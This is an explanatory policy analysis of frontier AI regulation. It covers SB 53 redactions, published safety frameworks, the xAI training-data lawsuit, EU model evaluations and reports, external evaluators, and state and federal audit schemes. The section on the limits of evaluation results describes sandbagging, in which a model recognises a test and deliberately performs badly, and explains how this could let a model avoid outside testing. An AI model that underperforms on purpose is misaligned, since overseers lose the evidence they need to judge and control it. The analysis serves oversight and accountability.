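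A draft framework might say, "Our system raises an alarm when more than 40 gigabytes leave the weight-storage cluster within an hour." A thief who read this could copy 39 gigabytes an hour and take a one-terabyte model in about 26 hours without setting off the alarm. The developer could remove the figure on cybersecurity grounds and note that it had withheld an alarm threshold. It would have a weaker case for removing the whole sentence, because the statute allows only necessary redactions, and knowing that a company monitors outgoing data helps a thief very little.

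Another sentence in the draft reads: "The chief executive may approve the release of a model above our highest risk threshold over the objections of the safety team." The company might badly want to remove this sentence because it is embarrassing, but SB 53 has no exception for that. Publishing it wouldn't help anyone steal the model or build a weapon, and it isn't plausibly a trade secret, which is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it. The sentence also bears directly on the decision to deploy, one of the ten required topics.

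Whether a redaction is justified will often be less clear. A developer might withhold the exact score at which a biology test triggers extra safeguards, arguing that the figure would help someone train a model to stay just below it. An outside researcher would reply that without the score nobody can tell whether the developer followed its own rule. The developer first decides what to redact, and SB 53 does not require it to send the unredacted text to the state. The five-year retention rule matters because the attorney general could presumably demand that text in an investigation. But somebody would first have to suspect that the redaction was improper.

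A developer can also avoid the redaction rules by leaving sensitive details out of its framework from the start. If it writes only "We monitor our systems for unusual activity", it has nothing to redact and no explanatory note to provide. How much the redaction rules achieve therefore depends on how detailed a framework must be, which is unsettled.

### What developers have published

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* both as its complete framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of its longer framework under the European Code of Practice. OpenAI thus considers the European summary detailed enough to serve as its whole framework in California. In its announcement of 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. The Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go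 beyond the law.

OpenAI sets out three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. A model in the lowest cyber tier offers help equivalent to public resources or assists with known methods of attack. A model in the middle tier removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the highest tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks when given only a general goal. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. It has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out.

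The tiers are clear enough to follow, but the document gives no test scores to separate them. OpenAI assigns a model to a tier by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. That may be sensible, since any single test can mislead, but it would make it difficult for an outsider to prove that OpenAI had chosen the wrong tier. OpenAI also says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, which meets the requirement to describe an approach but is almost impossible to violate.

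Two passages in OpenAI's public document seem to fall short of the rules they are meant to satisfy. The Code requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, but the document contains none, and OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory. The unredacted version may contain more. SB 53 covers all catastrophic risks from in-house use of models, but OpenAI applies its processes to internal models only "in some cases", and only to risks from a model circumventing oversight.

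OpenAI makes the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk for EU purposes. Material changes to the framework also go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public text doesn't identify who fills the other three roles in Measure 8.1, but refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares several developers' documents with the Code's measures, including those on deployment decisions and on allocating responsibility. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, covers eight companies and lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It lists none for the three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. All five frameworks date from between April and September 2025, before SB 53 took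 effect, so the comparison is a baseline for later versions and not a test of legal compliance. It also covers only the texts, which don't show how careful each company is in practice.

A company writing its first framework can start from METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document for an imaginary developer, with suggested wording and blank sections to fill in. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, based the sample mainly on the Code and placed it in the public domain. The sample may not meet every requirement of the Code, and a company still needs people who can test a model for dangerous capabilities to fill in the blanks honestly. But it reduces the drafting work, which would otherwise be nearly as great for a new entrant as for Google.

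### Trade secrets, compelled speech and the xAI lawsuit

Developers have two main legal objections to mandatory disclosure. They argue that it gives competitors information that was expensive to acquire, and that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak. The closest test of both objections is a lawsuit by xAI, the developer of Grok, against a different California AI law.

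That law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and has no compute threshold. Developers of generative AI that is publicly available in California must post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces the law's list of twelve topics, which include the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected the data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an illustrator might learn from a summary which data source to check, but that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

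xAI asked a federal court on 16 January to block the law while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), it argued that the law was too vague, took its valuable data without compensation and would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, an opinion piece in favour of the law, reply that AB 2013 does not require source code, model weights or trade secrets. They compare the summary to the list of ingredients on a food label. The comparison is fair for a topic such as whether the data includes personal information. It is weaker for the sources of the data, since a company may have spent a lot of money finding and licensing collections that its competitors do not know about.

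Judge Jesus Bernal rejected xAI's request for emergency relief in early March. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. He concluded that the law probably concerns commercial speech, which the government can regulate more freely, because the summaries help people choose between AI models. He found nothing in the statute to support xAI's argument that California was trying to influence its models' output. The law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that he held only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, and did not declare the law constitutional.

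xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California replied that the law served an important public interest in transparency (Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). The state also had support from free-speech advocates. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute, which is based at Columbia University and defends the First Amendment, argued that AI companies monopolise information about their own systems and that disclosure laws help people make informed decisions. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published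 a decision by 28 November.

The trade-secret objection is weaker against SB 53 than against AB 2013. A safety framework describes procedures more than data or algorithms, and the developer may redact any trade secret it contains. In Europe, the AI Office receives the unredacted text, but the AI Act requires it to keep that text confidential. A leak would still harm the developer, particularly if it included its forecasts of its own future capabilities.

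Compelled speech may be the more serious problem for SB 53, even if xAI loses its appeal. On 9 November the Ninth Circuit ruled on two Californian climate laws (Mayer Brown, *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling*, 2026). The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, because these are facts about the business that affect trading in its securities. It blocked requirements to report emissions along the supply chain and to publish a report on the company's climate-related financial risks and its measures to reduce them, finding that both probably violated the First Amendment.

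A list of training data resembles the emissions figures that the court allowed. A safety framework somewhat resembles the risk reports that the court blocked, since it concerns possible future harm and what the company is doing about it. California could answer that a framework mostly records facts about the company's own procedures, such as who approves a release, and that SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds. The summaries of risk assessments that large developers must add to their release reports would probably be easier to challenge on these grounds than the framework itself, because they require a company to publish its judgement of how likely its product is to contribute to a catastrophe.

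## Model evaluations and release reports

The risk assessments that large developers must summarise rest mainly on model evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards work. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to carry out these evaluations. Providers must use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks. California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to report on whatever tests they choose to run.

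### Testing abilities and testing safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do. To test whether a model can break into computer networks, a developer might build 40 practice networks, each with a hidden flaw, give the model a hacker's tools, and count how many networks it breaks into. If it breaks into 8 with one attempt at each, it scores 20%. But a real attacker could keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, five attempts per network would raise the expected score to 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

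"Elicitation" is the work of getting a model to show its full abilities. Under the Code of Practice, testers must be at least as skilled at this as the people likely to misuse the model, and must give it at least the tools it will have in normal use. They can also give it more computing time, better instructions or extra training. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the Code. It records flexible limits on the length of a model's work in cyber tests, and results based on five attempts in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

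A safeguard test measures how well a developer's protections work. Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks requests for help with real break-ins. Testers disguise such requests as school exercises or split them into harmless-looking steps, and the filter blocks all 300 attempts. This is encouraging, but a filter that fails on average once in every 200 independent attempts would still have a 22% chance of blocking all 300 (0.995^300), and thousands of users could make far more attempts than the testers did.

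The two tests need different versions of the model. A developer that runs the capability test with the filter on could mistake a refusal for an inability. The Code therefore gives evaluators access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. Even then, a success is much better evidence than a failure, because a model that fails to break into a network might have succeeded with better tools or instructions.

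### The Code's steps from risk to release

Article 55 does not name particular tests or prescribe an order of work. The Code supplies the detail, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers its safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Under Article 55, providers may rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, known as a harmonised standard. Complying with that standard would create a legal presumption that the provider meets the duties it covers, which Article 55 doesn't grant for following the Code. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

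The process in the European Commission's safety chapter starts with identifying risks. A signatory must always consider four:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks*, such as a model making it much easier to design or obtain a weapon.
- *Loss of control*, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*, meaning large and sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure.
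- *Harmful manipulation*, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on examples such as major accidents, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, such as a criminal group using the model to shut down several hospitals at once.

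The signatory then gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, academic research and interviews with experts. This evidence should influence the tests. If hospitals often run old software, for example, the practice networks should include some. The evaluations must produce accurate, reproducible results that are informative about the world outside the test. They must also include open-ended testing, since a fixed set of tasks can miss abilities that nobody thought to look for.

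Next, the signatory models how the harm could happen and estimates its probability and severity. It might put the yearly chance of a major hospital attack at 0.1–1% and the damage at €1–5 billion. Multiplying the two gives an expected harm of €1–50 million a year. The Code also accepts a verbal rating such as "moderate". Estimates this imprecise can't establish whether a model is safe, but the signatory has to write down its assumptions, and a regulator can challenge them.

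The signatory compares the results with the acceptance criteria in its safety framework and adds a safety margin. Suppose its framework starts a higher risk tier at 50% of the practice networks and the model scores 44%. If earlier tests of this kind underestimated models by ten points, the signatory should treat this model as having reached the tier. The signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting the release, then repeat the assessment.

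A signatory must complete this full process before putting a model on the market. During development, it can run lighter, automated tests at set points, such as after every doubling of training compute. It need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Under the Code, the level of detail should also be proportionate to the risk, so a modest update to a well-understood model should take much less work than a new design.

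### What goes into a Model Report

The signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. It also covers how the model works, what safeguards it has, and how the company expects to develop it over the next six months. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model. Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may include less detail where their size and capacity require it.

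For each relevant evaluation, the report must describe the tasks, the scoring and the results, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples would show the AI Office what an ordinary test run looks like but would rarely reveal unusual behaviour, since something that occurs in 1% of runs has only about a 5% chance of appearing in them. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the signatory must include any run that materially affects its understanding of a risk.

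A signatory must update the report when it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The cause could be a change to the model, such as further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. It could also be a new use, a serious incident or near miss, or a better test that reveals abilities earlier tests missed. If the signatory changes the model deliberately, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

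For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's abilities and behaviour haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no more dangerous than one that already qualifies as safe.

### External evaluators

In addition to the developer's own tests, the Code requires independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, unless one of two exceptions applies. An evaluator counts as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and can reach its own conclusions. An ordinary fee is presumably acceptable, but a testing firm that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet this definition.

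Evaluators need enough access to find what the developer may have missed. Depending on the test, this can include the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need computing power, engineering support and information about the model. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most tests, not as a fixed minimum. External evaluators often get only limited access, which makes their work less rigorous. If an outside laboratory has only three days with the public version, it can report some dangerous abilities, but its failure to find others is weak evidence that the model lacks them.

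One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not create materially different risk scenarios, and it must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that add no material risk. It must also have no other known difference that could materially increase the risk. The reference model must have gone through the full process under the Code, unless it was on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025 and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

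This exception probably helps established developers most. A signatory must know the reference model well. Under the Code, it is presumed to know models it built itself that well, so an established developer can draw on its earlier models. A start-up training its first model above 10^25 operations has no earlier systemic-risk model of its own, and to use another company's it would need nearly everything a full assessment requires, including the weights. The start-up may therefore need outside testing for a model that an established company could release without such testing.

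The other exception applies when a signatory can't find a qualified evaluator. The signatory must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It can then proceed without one, but it must justify the exception in its Model Report and allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, not counting contract negotiations, so a company that starts looking a month before release has probably started too late. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help.

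Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the external testing of eight models, including GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek's R1, with these rules. It covers testing before release, but the Code also requires the developer to give an adequate number of external evaluators free access afterwards, again with an exception for similarly safe models. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, or about six weeks.

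### What the American states require

The American release report is much shorter. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, every frontier developer must publish seven items when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, its kinds of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items is a test result, and a small developer could gather them all in an afternoon.

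A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its safety framework. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists the same items. The Illinois General Assembly also requires these summaries in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. In all three states, giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can arrange external tests before publishing anything.

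None of the three laws requires a particular test. A large developer chooses its own methods and describes them in its safety framework. New York's law may be harder to satisfy than California's because it requires the description to be "in detail". New York's regulator may also consider additional reporting and publication requirements. These could give the public more information about tests, but the regulator doesn't clearly have the power to prescribe a test.

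A developer must run a test or use external evaluators only if it has promised to in its framework. A company that has not promised external evaluation can meet the states' requirements by reporting that no outside evaluators took part.

State law also requires less of developers when they learn something new about a model after release. Suppose that three months after a release, a better test shows that the unchanged model can break into most of the practice networks. In Europe, the developer would probably have to update its Model Report. In the American states, it would not owe a new release report, because it hasn't modified the model. It still could not safely repeat its old claims about the risk, because it must avoid misleading statements.

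### One system card under different laws

Developers often publish a document called a system card or model card with a new model, and all three states accept one as the release report if it contains the required items. The table shows how far each part of an imaginary 2026 card would go towards meeting the two sets of rules, for a developer that has $2 billion in revenue and has signed the European Code.

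| Part of the card | American release report | European Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Covers most of the basic facts; the card also needs a website, a contact method and the kinds of output | Contributes to the description of the model |
| "The model broke into 20% of our practice networks" | Summarises a result, if the test formed part of a catastrophic-risk assessment | Needs the method, scoring, elicitation, any human comparison and random samples |
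| "An outside laboratory tested the model for ten days" | States the extent of third-party involvement | Needs the evaluator's access and resources, the reasons for choosing it and any available report |
| Results of a test of political persuasion | Goes beyond the requirements | Contributes to the assessment of harmful manipulation |
| "We consider the remaining risk acceptable" | May help to summarise the assessment | Needs a detailed justification and the conditions under which it would fail |

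The states' definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a developer may not have to summarise a test of how much the model helps a human hacker, even if it helps considerably. Under the Code, however, cyber offence clearly includes making attacks easier for malicious people. A developer that wrote its card only for California could therefore leave out a cyber result that the AI Office would consider important.

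One card can cover most of the American requirements, so companies that already publish detailed cards have little extra work to do. The card can't replace the Model Report, because the AI Office needs evidence many developers wouldn't want to publish. A sensible company would write the Model Report first and base the public card on it.

### How much the results can prove

A model might recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, which is known as sandbagging. The Code's definition of deception includes sandbagging, and signatories must use state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk. Testers can make the tasks more realistic, read the model's reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test, or train it further to see whether hidden abilities appear. These methods can fail. The Code notes that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder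 to identify, and that a model's reasoning may become harder for people to understand.

Sandbagging is a much bigger problem for reassuring results than for alarming ones, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake a successful break-in. Under the Code, a low score could also help a model qualify as similarly safe and avoid external testing, so the models that most need outside scrutiny might not get it, though the required safety margin offers some protection. In the American states, a developer that honestly reports a misleading result has a defence if its statement was reasonable at the time. That defence would be weak if its own testers had warned that the model seemed to recognise the test.

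Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. If an old model answers 96 of 100 questions correctly and a new one answers 97, the difference is smaller than the statistical error, which is about two points for either score. The new model could be far better at harder tasks, but this test can't show it. A developer that relied on such a benchmark could wrongly conclude that the new model was similarly safe. To prevent this, the Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks and treats better test methods as a possible reason to update a Model Report. A statute that named a particular benchmark would soon go out of date, so legislators have good reason to leave the choice of tests open, but someone competent then has to check the developer's choice.

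There may not be enough people who understand advanced models well enough to test them or to audit developers' compliance. A California State Assembly committee analysis of a 2025 draft of SB 53 said that the draft delayed yearly audits until 2030 so that a "nascent" industry of AI auditors could grow. The experts who led drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models could be above the EU's compute threshold within a few years.

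If a team needs 20 business days to test one model for one of the four specified risks, testing ten new models a year for all four would take roughly 800 team-days, or the work of about four full-time teams. Testing 200 models would take roughly 16,000 team-days, or more than 70 teams. The exception for similarly safe models would reduce this work, perhaps by a lot, but tests for other risks and repeat tests after major changes would add to it.

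The exception for developers that can't find an evaluator prevents this shortage from blocking releases. It also creates a poor incentive, because a developer that offers little money or an inconvenient schedule may attract no qualified applicants and then release its model without an external test. When the AI Office reads the justification in the Model Report, it should ask what terms the developer offered as well as how long the call stayed open.

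## Independent audits

An independent auditor checks whether a developer has obeyed the law and followed its own safety framework, whereas an external evaluator tests what a model can do. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks, and to have its chief risk officer approve the results before release. An evaluator would test the model on practice networks, while an auditor would ask for the test records, the approval and the release date. If the approval came two days after the release, the developer broke its own rule, even if the model was harmless. A developer can also pass an audit with a dangerous model if its framework is lenient enough and it does what the framework requires.

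The European Code gives similar work to those responsible for assurance, usually the company's own internal auditors, while Illinois's SB 315 requires an outside auditor.

### How the Illinois audit works

Every large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit it. Under the enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly, the duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2028 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty begins on 1 April. It must have its framework from 1 January, without a 90-day grace period.

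The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could apparently hire its first auditor in December 2028 and publish the report well into 2029. An early start would achieve little, because the framework duty begins on the same day as the audit duty. An auditor who arrived in January 2028 would find almost no record of anyone following the framework.

The auditor examines compliance with section 10 of the Act, which covers the framework, release reports, summaries of risks from internal use, misleading statements and redactions. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would therefore check whether the company followed the incident procedures in its framework, but not necessarily whether it told the state about an incident within 72 hours. This omission is odd because Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its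 own only if the federal law requires audits that cover incident reporting. Morrison Foerster notes that California and New York have no audit condition in their versions of this rule.

An auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. It must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists, although one that hired its first specialist for this job might lack the required experience. Illinois neither licenses nor registers auditors, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor meets these requirements.

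Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, so an auditor clearly can't own shares in the developer. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether a firm could audit a developer while also earning consulting fees from it. The Act also doesn't limit how many years in a row the same firm may do the audit.

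The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. For security, the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement and take no notes or copies. Outsiders don't routinely see what a developer has redacted, and this access partly solves that problem. An auditor in Illinois will see the redacted text and, because the redaction rules are in section 10, can report that the developer removed a sentence only because it was embarrassing.

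The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied", a term the Act also leaves undefined. Suppose a company promised 12 tests for each of four models and carried out 47 of the 48. If it skipped a repeat of a routine test, most auditors would probably call that substantial compliance. If it skipped the only test of whether its most capable model could help with biological weapons, completing 98% of the tests would not be a good excuse. An auditor has to weigh each failure by the risk it created, which takes technical knowledge, and two competent auditors could disagree. Whatever the verdict, the report must describe any material deviations, the reasons for them, and any recommendations for improvement.

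A favourable audit verdict may not protect the developer from a penalty. The version of the bill that the Senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly, lets the attorney general sue a large developer that "fails to comply" with its framework. This provision omits the word "substantially", so an honest report of one skipped test could provide the evidence for a penalty of up to $1 million. The same maximum applies to a first failure to have the audit done. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer auditors who report few deviations.

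The report must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to implement the rules and given them the power to do so. It must name everyone involved in the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain the auditor's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. If the company showed the auditor its policies but no test logs, that should be clear from this part of the report. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

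Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. It must keep the unredacted report for as long as it has a frontier model deployed, plus five years. The developer may redact the report on the same grounds as the framework, and officials who ask to see the report may also receive a redacted version. But the Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during investigations.

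### California regulates auditors but requires no audits

California nearly required audits before Illinois did. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required a yearly outside audit, as would earlier versions of SB 53, starting in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of audits among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee still listed the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents, but cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

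On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable ways to measure them. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the designation criteria and the procedures for suspending or removing an organisation. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The January version of the bill would have given this work to a new state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

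Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether an organisation has enough technical experts and whether its operations and management are independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay the organisation reasonable market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on its findings. Once designated, the organisation must report each year on its methods and on any funding changes that could affect its independence.

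AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI model that are necessary for compliance with state law. To register, auditors must pay a fee and supply information such as their qualifications and the standards they apply. The state must say publicly that it doesn't endorse the auditors. Registration is therefore weaker evidence of competence than designation under SB 813, which requires an auditor to convince the state of its expertise.

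The conduct rules in AB 1405 are more specific than those in Illinois. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control it designed for the company. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, after written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem.

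An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or negotiating such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and ask the company about a job a few days later. The longer ban would have been useful because the people best qualified to audit a frontier developer are also people it might want to hire.

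Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires developers to be audited. AB 1405 regulates auditors, and SB 813 expressly does not require anyone who develops or operates an AI system to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who authored SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer may still choose to be audited, partly because SB 813 makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from its model. The largest developers will need audits for Illinois anyway and may want one report that serves both purposes.

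BSA, a software industry group, argued that California should decide where independent verification is necessary before building a system to regulate verifiers. It also warned against favouring particular methods before they have matured. That worry is reasonable if the state's early choices become fixed, although SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. Waiting also has a drawback, because auditors have little reason to set up in business until someone defines the qualifications. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws begin building the infrastructure for future audit requirements, and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

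### Judging whether a framework is good enough

The federal FRONTIER Act would go further than Illinois by requiring outsiders to judge the safety framework itself. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July 2026.

The bill would require large developers to undergo a yearly outside compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The very largest would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the verifier would assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It could see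 unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

A developer's framework might allow the release of any model unless it helps more than 90% of untrained volunteers complete the hardest steps in making a biological weapon. If the developer releases a model that helps 60% of them, it has followed its framework and would pass a compliance audit on this point, but a verifier would probably find the framework inadequate. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, compares a compliance audit to a quick check that a student's essay answers the question, and verification to the much harder work of judging its arguments.

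| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with the duty starting in 2028 | Bill | Bill |
| Developers covered | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years |
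| Main question | Has the developer substantially complied with section 10? | Does the developer follow its framework? | Do its framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report every six months |
| Licence for the outside firm | None | None | From the Department of Commerce |
| Who receives the report | The public and state officials, with redactions | The public and federal and participating state officials, with redactions | The developer and the Department of Commerce, at the same time |

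The bill counts mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard is hard to apply. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $40 billion a year and thinks a catastrophe would cause $2 trillion in damage. If the verifier puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1%, the expected damage is $20 billion a year and the model passes. At 3%, it is $60 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance of an event that has never happened, so the outcome may depend on which verifier does the assessment.

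That matters because, as King explains, each developer would choose its own licensed verifier. The developer would presumably also pay, since it has to retain the verifier and the sponsors' summary includes no public fund for this. The bill offers some protection against verifiers favouring their clients. The Under Secretary would license and oversee verifiers, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on their independence from the AI industry. Breaking the verification rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day. Going without a verifier for 100 days could therefore cost $100 million, compared with $1 million for a first missed audit in Illinois.

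If Congress passed the bill, it would probably displace Illinois's audit requirement. The bill would stop states from imposing new obligations concerning third-party audits, verification and incident reports for catastrophic risks, and its sponsors list SB 315 among the laws this clause targets. Illinois might argue that its audit requirement is no longer new. If the requirement were displaced, a developer with $600 million in revenue that had spent less than $1 billion on AI development would not have to undergo any audit.

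### When the audited company pays

In all of these systems, the developer can choose and pay its auditor. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client, so even one with a fixed fee and no shares in the company has a reason to be lenient. An experiment in a quite different industry suggests how serious this conflict can be.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there had to submit yearly pollution reports from private auditors whom they chose and paid themselves. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and followed them for two years. One group kept the usual arrangement. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and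 sent independent engineers to repeat the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (airborne dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. In the reformed group, auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Plants in that group also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the heaviest polluters. Auditors who worked under both arrangements reported more truthfully when the plant had not hired them, so the results aren't simply due to the reformed group getting more honest auditors.

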